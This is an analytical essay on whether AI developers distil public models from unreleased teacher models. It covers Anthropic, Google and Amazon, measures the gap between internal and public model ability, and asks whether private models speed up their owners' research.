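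When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the YouTube commentator Nick Saraev noticed that its scores were often about halfway between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Saraev thought such a regular pattern was unlikely to be chance and suggested that Opus 4.7 was a distilled and weakened version of Mythos Preview, according to OpenClawDatabase's *Opus 4.7 Benchmarks* (2026).

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Saraev gave Mythos Preview a score of about 75%, which put Opus 4.7 almost exactly in the middle. Anthropic's figure was 77.8%. Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* (2026) reproduces the company's full launch table, from which it is possible to calculate how much of the gap Opus 4.7 closed on each test:

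| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 91.3% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 88% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 78.0% | 79.6% | 77% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 84.7% | 91.0% | 93.2% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 80.8% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software engineering) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 45% |
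| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4% | 69.4% | 82.0% | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 53.3% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 12% |
| CyberGym (cybersecurity) | 73.8% | 73.1% | 83.1% | None; score fell |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 83.7% | 79.3% | 86.9% | None; score fell |

Only the two SWE-bench results are close to halfway. Saraev noticed the smaller gain on command-line tasks and suggested that Anthropic had held this ability back for safety. That explanation may be right, but it turns an exception to the pattern into further support for the theory.

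Even if a model scored exactly halfway between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on every benchmark, that would be weak evidence of distillation, because distillation doesn't consistently produce that pattern. A student can score far below its teacher, or above it, as Mistral's smallest Ministral 3 model did on competition mathematics. Any model better than Opus 4.6 but weaker than Mythos Preview would also score between them, whether or not it was distilled.

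Anthropic's public statements suggest several other explanations for the gains. Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026, compared with August 2025 for Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Opus 4.7 also accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models could. Anthropic says this helps with work that depends on fine visual detail, so it may account for much of the improvement on OSWorld and CharXiv, which require reading screens and charts. Anthropic also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, which would explain the lack of progress on CyberGym.

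Opus 4.7 also splits text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6. A model's parameters are tuned to a particular set of tokens, so a developer that changes the set usually repeats pretraining. Opus 4.7 is therefore unlikely to be just Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on text from Mythos Preview, but it could still be a new base model that learned from Mythos Preview in post-training.

Opus 4.7 scores close to the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's capability index, so there is no unusual jump for an unreleased teacher to explain. However, a better teacher could be one of the ways Anthropic kept up with that trend.

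Later releases weaken the theory further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 places that model's abilities between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Eight weeks later, Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests and ahead of them on some. We would expect this progression from any series of models that improves every couple of months, with or without a Mythos-class teacher.

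Saraev's claim that Opus 4.7 is a cut-down Mythos Preview is therefore unsupported. The weaker claim that Opus 4.7's post-training included some text from Mythos Preview is plausible. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in time for that training, was using it to generate data, and says that it trained Opus 4.7 on text from other models.

### What Anthropic says about synthetic data

Anthropic has become slightly more open about its training data. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, it listed "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among the sources, as Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records. Either people or models could have written that data.

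By 2026, Anthropic was using the phrase "synthetic data generated by other models" to describe some of its models' training data. Anthropic applies the phrase to Opus 4.7, and it also appears in the system card for Opus 4.8 and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) uses the same phrase for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. So each of these models learned partly from text that other models wrote.

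The phrase is not evidence of a larger teacher, because Anthropic also used it for Mythos Preview, which was far more capable than anything the company had trained before. Any other Claude models that wrote data for Mythos Preview must have been weaker than it. They could still have produced useful data, for example if they wrote many solutions to a programming problem and only those that passed the tests were kept. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the "other models" are all its own.

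Opus 5.5 is the obvious teacher for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, and a developer with a strong large model has good reason to use it to train smaller ones. But customers can buy Opus 5.5, so this would be distillation from a released teacher.

The EU form for Opus 5 is better evidence of unreleased teachers than any of the system cards. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic states that some of the synthetic data came from "Anthropic models not available on the market" and that training may include data from its employees' use of "internal-only model versions". Records of that use normally contain the internal model's answers, so this could be a second way for an unreleased model to teach a released one.

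These unreleased models may not be large. Anthropic saves snapshots of each model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards. An early snapshot of Opus 5 or a narrow specialist of the kind DeepSeek and NVIDIA use would fit Anthropic's answer on the form. Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, is another candidate if it was ready in time.

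It is unclear whether the answer covers Mythos Preview. The model was never open to the public, but selected customers could pay to use it, so Anthropic might have counted it as on the market.

Fable 5 was on general sale by the time Anthropic filled in the form, so it belongs under the question about models on the market, which requires the developer to name them. OpenAI named three for GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic gave only broad types, such as large language models and speech-to-text models. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an independent assessment of the form, gave it a C for transparency and criticised Anthropic for not listing the models that generated synthetic data. Naming the models would have shown whether Fable 5 generated any of Opus 5's training data.

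Anthropic entered "not applicable" in the form's space for any earlier model that Opus 5 modifies. As with OpenAI's similar answers, this is evidence against the model being a cut-down copy of a larger one, but not against distillation.

### Why Fable and Mythos are not student and teacher

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a single model with two sets of safeguards, so neither could have been the other's teacher. They resemble a student and its teacher only in how they are released, since anyone can buy Fable 5 while only selected organisations can use the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of one model. The 5.2 versions, which Willison reports came out together on 10 November, are also a single model.

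In Anthropic's apps, Fable 5's classifiers send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with attempts to distill the model or build rival frontier models. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 did far better. From those scores alone, a reader could easily mistake Fable 5 for a smaller model that had failed to learn its teacher's cyber skills.

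In other subjects, where the classifiers don't intervene, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have broadly comparable scores. This suggests that Fable 5 is not a much smaller student of Mythos 5, because such a student would probably have lost some of its teacher's factual knowledge, as the Ministral 3 models did.

Treating Mythos 5 as Fable 5's teacher would also inflate estimates of training compute by counting their shared training run twice. Any teacher of Fable 5 has to be a different model, such as Mythos Preview, and only that model's training would add to the total compute behind Fable 5.

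## Evidence of larger teachers at Google

Google has published more about distilling its own models than OpenAI or Anthropic has. It named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it also sold access to 1.5 Pro. The best evidence that Google also has unreleased teachers is a short answer from Jeff Dean, its chief AI scientist, in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast.

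### How Google distills Gemini

Google sells most generations of Gemini in several sizes. Pro is the large one, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is smaller still. In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google described Flash as "online distilled" from the much larger Pro. "Online" normally means the teacher runs while the student trains, instead of supplying stored predictions.

A year later, Google was storing a teacher's next-token probabilities. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that models of "Flash size and below" learn from them. To save space, Google keeps only k entries for each token, much as NVIDIA kept 128. This still multiplies the amount of training data to store and move by k, a number that Google doesn't give.

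Google considered this worthwhile because of the "significant quality improvement" in the smaller models, but gave no figure and didn't name the teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the obvious candidate, since it belongs to the same family and its training data ends in the same month as Flash's, January 2025. Customers could use 2.5 Pro, so this teacher was probably released too.

### The gain Google measured in Gemma

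Google has been more precise about Gemma, its family of small models that anyone can download. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the students on soft targets alone, at a temperature of 1.

To measure the benefit of distillation, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and once on text alone. The model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with the teacher and 60.3 without it. Meta published no such comparison for Maverick.

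The test favors distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. By the usual rules of thumb, training the student took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and running the teacher over the same text took another 7 × 10^21. With that extra compute, the model without a teacher could have trained on more than twice as much text. But it had already trained on about ten times the optimal amount for its size, so more text would probably not have closed the seven-point gap.

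Google describes the teacher for Gemma 2 only as "a large model." However, it chose a 7-billion-parameter teacher for its test so that the ratio of teacher size to student size would match the one planned for the real models, 27 billion to 9 billion parameters. This suggests that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Google released, taught the 9-billion-parameter version.

The teacher of Gemma 3 is harder to identify. Hugging Face quotes Google's statement that post-training relied on distillation from "a large IT teacher", where IT means instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions). Even the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, learned this way, so its teacher was probably a Gemini model. Google could have used either a version it was selling or an internal one.

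Hugging Face infers that Google also distilled Gemma 4, because its post-training recipe is similar. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Like the similar answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, this statement doesn't rule out distillation.

### Does a good small model need a large one?

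Dean told Latent Space that to get a highly capable model of modest size, "you have to have the frontier model" first and then distill it. He argued that soft targets let a small model keep learning from many passes over the same data, which it couldn't do with hard labels alone. In his experience, the small model can come very close to the largest model's performance.

Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who now help lead Gemini, co-wrote the 2015 paper that named distillation. Their early work at Google used 300 million images and about 50 models, each specialising in a group of categories such as mammals or indoor scenes. Running 50 models for every user was impractical, so they distilled them into one. Dean said that today Google often distils from a single, much larger model instead.

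In May 2026, Dean, Vinyals and two other Gemini leaders, Noam Shazeer and Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave an interview that appears in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. They said Google now distills one excellent teacher into one student, with modest changes to the 2015 recipe and without the old temperature tricks. When the conversation turned to details, one of them jokingly told another not to give the recipe away.

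The group also said that each new generation of Flash tends to outperform the previous generation of Pro. Dean had made the same point in February to show how well distillation works. This pattern is weaker evidence than the Gemma 2 test because Google also improved its data, architecture and reinforcement learning between generations.

Dean's view seems to conflict with the finding that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, but he may well be right about commercial models, because they train for a very long time. For Gemma 3, Google trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one, and found that the small teacher was better for short training and the large one for long training. This fits the scaling work of Busbridge and colleagues, in which a student that trains for longer can benefit from a better teacher.

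But his argument only requires a teacher better than the student. Pro is better than Flash, so Google's need for a large model is not evidence that it has an unreleased model larger than Pro.

### What happened to Ultra

Google launched Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. Subscribers got access to Ultra in February 2024, and a week later Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it said performed about as well as Ultra with less compute. Google has not released an Ultra model since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list that runs to November 2026, includes many versions of Pro and Flash but no later Ultra.

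One suspicion is that Google still trains Ultra models and uses them only as teachers. Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Dean whether Google was "just sitting on Ultra" and distilling from it. Dean replied that Google had many kinds of models, including internal ones "not necessarily meant to be released or served". He added that Google could distill from its Pro models "as well" into Flash.

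The words "as well" suggest that some of the internal models are teachers too. Dean was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent such models. But he was giving an unscripted answer to a casual question. He didn't name an internal model, give its size or say which product it had taught, and he neither confirmed nor denied that Google had a new Ultra. The internal models could include narrow specialists, like those that taught DeepSeek-V4, and these would not need to be large.

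A remark in the May interview is slight evidence against a giant internal model. The group said that current models are far more capable than those of three or four years ago but not much bigger. That would be odd to say if Google's best teacher were many times larger than anything it had trained before, although the group may have been thinking only of products.

A simpler explanation for Ultra's disappearance is that Google had little reason to keep selling Gemini 1.0 Ultra once 1.5 Pro could match it with less compute. This explains why Google dropped that model better than it explains why no later generation included a new Ultra. For those generations, Google may have decided that a larger model wasn't worth the compute, or it may have trained one that disappointed.

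The evidence that a larger model taught Pro is weaker still. In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google mentions distillation only for Flash and smaller models. Google is fairly open about the technique, so the omission of Pro is reasonable evidence that Pro didn't learn from soft targets in pretraining. Google used "the model itself" to help with quality control in post-training and used models to score answers during reinforcement learning, but neither practice requires a model larger than Pro.

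The evidence for the next generation is no stronger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. This makes it less likely that 3 Pro is a cut-down Ultra, but an Ultra could still have taught it.

### Gemini 3 and the missing 3.5 Pro

Google's recent model cards include a line for "model dependencies". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states there that "Gemini 3 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Pro". If 3 Pro was the teacher, Google did not keep it internal, since it had released 3 Pro a month before Flash.

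The phrase "based on" doesn't necessarily mean distillation, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* also uses it, probably to mean that 3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of 3 Pro. For Flash, it could mean that Google distilled 3 Pro, cut it down, or both, or it could refer mainly to a shared architecture. Given how Google made earlier Flash models, distillation very likely played a part.

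Google describes the later 3.5 Flash as based on 3 Flash in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), and 3.6 Flash as based on 3.5 Flash in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Neither model card mentions a larger teacher, but Google could still have used one, since a developer can start from an existing small model and improve it with a new teacher.

Gemini 3.5 Pro is the best candidate for a specific unreleased teacher at Google. According to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026), the model missed its June launch, and in July Google was still testing it with partners and promising to launch it "as soon as it's ready". By early November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards didn't include it, although the list covers even minor audio and image models. So Google seems never to have made 3.5 Pro generally available.

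3.5 Pro might have taught 3.5 Flash. Google had planned to release Pro in June, so Pro had probably finished much of its training by the time Flash came out on 19 May. The Gemini leaders also suggested at Flash's launch that it was better than the previous Pro, which would make the new Pro the more natural teacher. If Flash was distilled from the new Pro, Google released the student first and then ran into trouble with the teacher, as Meta did with Behemoth.

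It is still a guess that 3.5 Flash was distilled from 3.5 Pro. Google has not described 3.5 Pro as a teacher, and 3.5 Flash could have overtaken the previous Pro through reinforcement learning. Whatever delayed 3.5 Pro, which is still unreleased, might also have made it a poor teacher.

### Argon

In July, Google called its work on Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" (9to5Google). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the resulting model on 30 September, and Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, so it did not stay internal for long.

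Argon counts against the idea that Google reserves its largest training runs for teachers, because it probably came from the biggest run Google has talked about, and anyone can use it. Its name doesn't indicate whether it is a Pro or an Ultra. If it is Ultra-sized, Google is selling Ultra again under another name.

Google has not named a teacher for Argon. Versions of Gemini 3.5 Pro were available internally and could have generated some of Argon's training data, but so could several released models.

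Argon itself may have been an unreleased teacher for a short time. Google published the model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, about six weeks before customers could use Argon. If an early version of Argon helped train 3.8 Flash, the student came out before its teacher. Nothing Google has published shows that this happened. A future Gemini 4 Flash is a more likely student, and Argon would already be on sale when it came out.

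Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of Google's own research, but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. This is a small reason to doubt that Google has an internal model far more capable than Argon. It is almost no evidence about a teacher that is merely larger, since a model can predict text very well and still be little help with research.

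### Which teachers could the public use?

| Student | Most likely teacher | Could the public use the teacher? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | Google named both |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | Yes | Google's planned size ratio |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Google confirmed distillation but not the teacher |
| Gemma 3 | A Gemini model | Unknown | Google called the teacher "large" |
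| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Google said "based on" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.5 Pro | Yes for 3.1 Pro, no for 3.5 Pro | Timing and Google's usual practice |

Google clearly distills large models into small ones, and the large model is usually one that customers can buy. Dean came close to saying that Google also uses some unreleased teachers, so it probably does. No public evidence shows that any of these teachers is larger than Pro, or that Google has a secret Ultra model.

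### Amazon's Nova Premier

Amazon has gone further than Google by selling a large model explicitly as a teacher. In December 2024 it released three smaller Nova models and announced a fourth, Nova Premier, which was still in training. It promoted Premier as its most capable model for complex tasks and the best teacher for distilling custom models. Premier went on sale at the end of April 2025. Meta had introduced Behemoth in much the same way earlier that month but did not release it.

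Amazon's distillation service, like OpenAI's, lets customers fine-tune a smaller model on a stronger model's answers to their own prompts. Customers can also compare Premier directly with its student, which Meta's users could never do with Behemoth.

If Amazon used an unfinished version of Premier to train the three smaller models, Premier was an unreleased teacher for about five months before Amazon began selling it. A teacher's release doesn't show which models the developer had already trained with it.

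## Measuring the gap between internal and public ability

The release delay is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. The ability gap is the difference in ability, on a given day, between the best internal model and the best model the public can use. A developer can keep its best model internal for years and still have a small ability gap, as long as the models it sells keep improving.

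### How a teacher can keep the gap open

Suppose a developer finishes a new teacher every six months, and each scores 6 points higher than the last on some index of ability. The developer never releases the teachers, but three months after finishing each one, it releases a student that scores 2 points lower than its teacher.

| Month | What the developer does | Best internal model | Best public model | Ability gap |
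|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes teacher A | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 3 | Releases student A | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 6 | Finishes teacher B | 106 | 98 | 8 |
| 9 | Releases student B | 106 | 104 | 2 |
| 12 | Finishes teacher C | 112 | 104 | 8 |

The gap varies between 2 and 8 points. If the developer released each teacher after three months of testing, it would vary between 0 and 6. So the three-month wait accounts for 6 points of the 8-point maximum, and selling students instead of teachers adds the other 2.

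These teachers are never released, so they have no release delay. A more useful measure is the catch-up time, which is the time from a model's first internal use until the public can use one at least as good. Student B is the first public model to beat teacher A, so teacher A's catch-up time is nine months. If student A had matched its teacher, the catch-up time would have been three months.

Good distillation can make the ability gap look small on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8% on MATH, only 4.5 points below R1, but was 22 points behind on GPQA, a science test. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. An outsider who measured the gap with mathematics problems or a chat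 leaderboard could therefore miss most of it.

### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic provided the best measurement of an ability gap in April 2026, when it scored the restricted Mythos Preview and the newly released Opus 4.7 on the same index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index. Anthropic calculates it from the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

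The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every test together, on one scale. In its standard form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and an a of 0.2, a model with an ability of 161 should score 77%. Because every benchmark is on the same scale, Anthropic can estimate a model's ability from its scores on only some of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability is set at 130 to fix the scale.

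Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, or about 1.13 a month. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above.

| Comparison | Points | Months at 13.6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview above the line | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.7 above the line | 1.0 | 0.9 |
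| Difference between the two | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The line rose by about 0.3 points in the nine days between the two announcements, so the gap in actual scores was nearer 4.5 points, or four months. Until 16 April, the gap was wider because the best Claude model on general sale was Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. If Opus 4.6 sat on the line, Mythos Preview led it by about 8 points, or seven months. Opus 4.7 is a fair stand-in for the best public model from any company, since Axios reported that Anthropic's launch chart showed it beating GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several key benchmarks.

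The four-month figure is much less precise than it looks. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's best version ran from 156.2 to 162.8, a range equal to about six months of progress. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few were useful for estimating its score. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

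The estimated gap also depends on which date is used for each model. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February. Plotted on that date, the April score would be about 7.4 points above the line, or six and a half months ahead, though the early version may have been weaker. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, suspects that Anthropic evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models, so the comparison may be uneven.

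The gap in months also doesn't predict when public models will catch up. At the old pace, Anthropic's public models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early September. Anthropic reported on 28 May that Opus 4.8 had not passed it, but Fable 5 did on 9 June, 15 weeks after Mythos Preview was first used internally.

### What happened to the gap after April

| Model | Index score | 95% interval | Could the public use it? |
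|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, best version | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 | No, selected customers only |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | Yes, as Fable 5, from June |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | Yes, from July |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | Yes, as Fable 5.1, from September |

Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, so differences of a point or less are not meaningful. By this measure, public models had caught up with every model in the table by September. The gap reopened for 19 days in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was again the best Claude model available to the public.

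Fable 5 also left a gap in the subjects its safeguards block, including building frontier language models, which Anthropic blocked to avoid speeding up rival developers that might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's staff can use Mythos 5 to build pretraining pipelines or design AI chips, for example, while Fable 5's users get an older Opus model for these tasks. Opus 4.8 was on the old line, and Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been, so the gap in this field was still roughly 6 points, or more than five months.

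The lead of Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, is harder to measure. On the index it is only about 1.5 points, or about six weeks of progress. But Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guesses that the index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic didn't train it in a broad range of general skills.

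The test is probably CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic found that Opus 5, which anyone can buy, also beat Mythos 5 on CoBench. So the gap between public models and Model 2 may be smaller than the comparison with Mythos 5 suggests.

### Results from unreleased models

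Other developers haven't published an index that covers their internal models. What they have published are announcements, which at least have dates.

| Internal model | First public sign of its ability | When the public got it, or an equal | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 preview | December 2024 | April 2025, in a different version | Turning it into a product |
| Meta's Behemoth | April 2025 | Never released, but o1 already beat it on two tests | Disappointing results |
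| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | July 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, after internal use from 24 February | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | Testing, then fear of misuse |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | August 2026 | No release planned | Anthropic calls it exploratory |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Early September 2026 | Safety concerns |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Staged launch |
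| Anthropic's elliptic-curve model | 16 October 2026 | Possibly 10 November 2026, as Fable 5.2 | Unclear |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's cryptography models | 5 December 2026 | Not yet | Still in testing |

Nearly all of these dates understate the delay, because developers have usually used a model for some time before they announce anything. Astra, for example, already existed when Axios reported in mid-August that OpenAI was slowing the model's release over its possible cyber abilities. Mythos Preview is the only model with a published date of first internal use. Laws that make developers report internal use could provide more of these dates.

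Two of the results from late 2026 concern cryptography. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out where the "seed" numbers behind widely used US encryption standards came from. People had wondered about this for years, and the model found the answer in less than half an hour. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result. If the model was an early Fable 5.2, which is a guess, the public got access to it 25 days later.

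The second result could involve a much longer wait. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic had already paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so its model has no obvious release date.

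These results are impressive, but measuring the ability gap would require giving a public model the same problems as the internal one, with the same tools and computing time. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, made a comparison closer to this before Fable 5's release. It gave the underlying model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that none of the public models METR had tested could solve.

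Meta's case shows why the comparison should include other companies' models. Behemoth was better than anything Meta had released, but OpenAI's o1, which people could already use, beat it on two tests. On those tests, Meta's internal model was not ahead of what was publicly available.

### Which gaps come from teaching?

Most of the delays in the table would have happened without any distillation, because testing or safety concerns caused them. Anthropic may have used Mythos Preview to generate training data throughout the 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out, but that wasn't why the public had to wait.

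Distillation usually narrows the ability gap between internal and public models. If text from Mythos Preview helped to train Opus 4.7, which is plausible but unproven, it brought the public model closer to the internal one. Distillation creates a gap only when the developer sells the student as a replacement for the teacher, and the gap is then whatever ability the student did not gain from the teacher. The clearest example is Behemoth's 3.9-point lead over Maverick on GPQA Diamond. But Meta probably withheld Behemoth because its performance was disappointing, so the company might have had an unreleased model with a similar lead even without distillation.

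Model 2 is the most likely current case of a lasting gap between internal and public ability that comes from using an internal model as a teacher, but only if Anthropic trains a public model on the data Model 2 generates. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it does.

### Does a private model speed up its owner's research?

An internal model could matter more than its test scores suggest if it helps its developer build the next one. The argument is that the developer's researchers get more done with the internal model than rivals can with public ones, so the next internal model arrives sooner or is better. That model would help even more, so the developer's lead would grow each time.

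Mythos Preview initially appears to fit this argument. Anthropic split its trend into an earlier and a later part and compared the slopes. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic made the split. The highest figure comes from splitting at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models in the later part, so that figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's uncertain score.

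Anthropic gave several reasons to think that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had made them without much help from AI. It admits that it can least support this evidence in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Mowshowitz attributes the jump to the model's size.

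The jump also doesn't show what Mythos Preview itself could do for research, because it came too early: earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview. Later models are a better test. If the gains were compounding, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was, but the two were above it by similar amounts. This looks like a single step up followed by progress at the old pace, but the index may be too imprecise at this level to detect a modest acceleration.

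### How large is the advantage?

In an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled overall progress, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It thought a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold.

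If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold productivity gain doubles it, then a fourfold gain increases it by about 30%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would increase it by about 75%.

Both figures overstate the advantage over rivals, because rivals use AI too. If the best public models already tripled a researcher's productivity, Mythos Preview would raise it by only another third. That would speed up overall progress by about 6% under Anthropic's assumption or 12% under Greenblatt's. Over the 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic would have gained between six and 13 days. The tripling is invented, but the advantage would be modest for any similar figure.

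Internal use also costs money. If a researcher's AI agents wrote 10 million tokens a day, they would cost $1,250 a day at Mythos Preview's list price. That is close to the daily pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, who earns about $350,000 a year by Epoch AI's estimate. The true cost is probably lower than the list price, but the agents also take up chips that could be used for experiments.

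Rivals can also learn from a leader without using its model. Epoch AI describes researchers changing jobs, gossiping and reconstructing methods from public hints. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had a head start with Mythos Preview, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on most coding and science tests.

Epoch AI judged in April that the research gains from running one's own best models were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. In July, Anthropic found that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement, and that the total effect was still short of a doubling. The effect may be growing. In August, Anthropic reported early signs of potential acceleration and less confidence in its assessment, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy. Google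 DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole.

Most of this evidence comes from the developers, and outsiders have found some of it thin. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people and give them more precise answer choices. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original February report, but it also considered later evidence.

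### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable.

The wait directly limits the head start an internal model gives its owner, but only slightly. On the assumptions above, Anthropic would lose one to two days of progress if it went two weeks without a Mythos-class model. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would still have had 13 weeks of private use before Fable 5 came out.

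If writing training data counts as capabilities research, developers have to wait at least two weeks before using a new teacher model to train students, which could slightly delay the public models as well. If it doesn't count, the new model could generate training data from its first day, while researchers would still have to wait to use it.

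## Estimating training compute when the largest run is a teacher

A developer may never sell the model from its largest training run. Estimates of the compute behind a released model can then differ by a factor of 20 or more, depending on whether they include the teacher's compute. The right figure depends on the purpose of the estimate.

### Three totals

Let N_S be the student's active parameters and D_S its training tokens, and let N_T and D_T be the same for the teacher. The formulas use the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for a forward pass.

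| Total | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student-only compute | 6 N_S D_S | How much compute did the released model's own run take? |
| Student plus teacher passes | 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S | How much does one more student take if the teacher already exists? |
| Lineage compute | 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T | How much would a developer need to make the student from scratch? |

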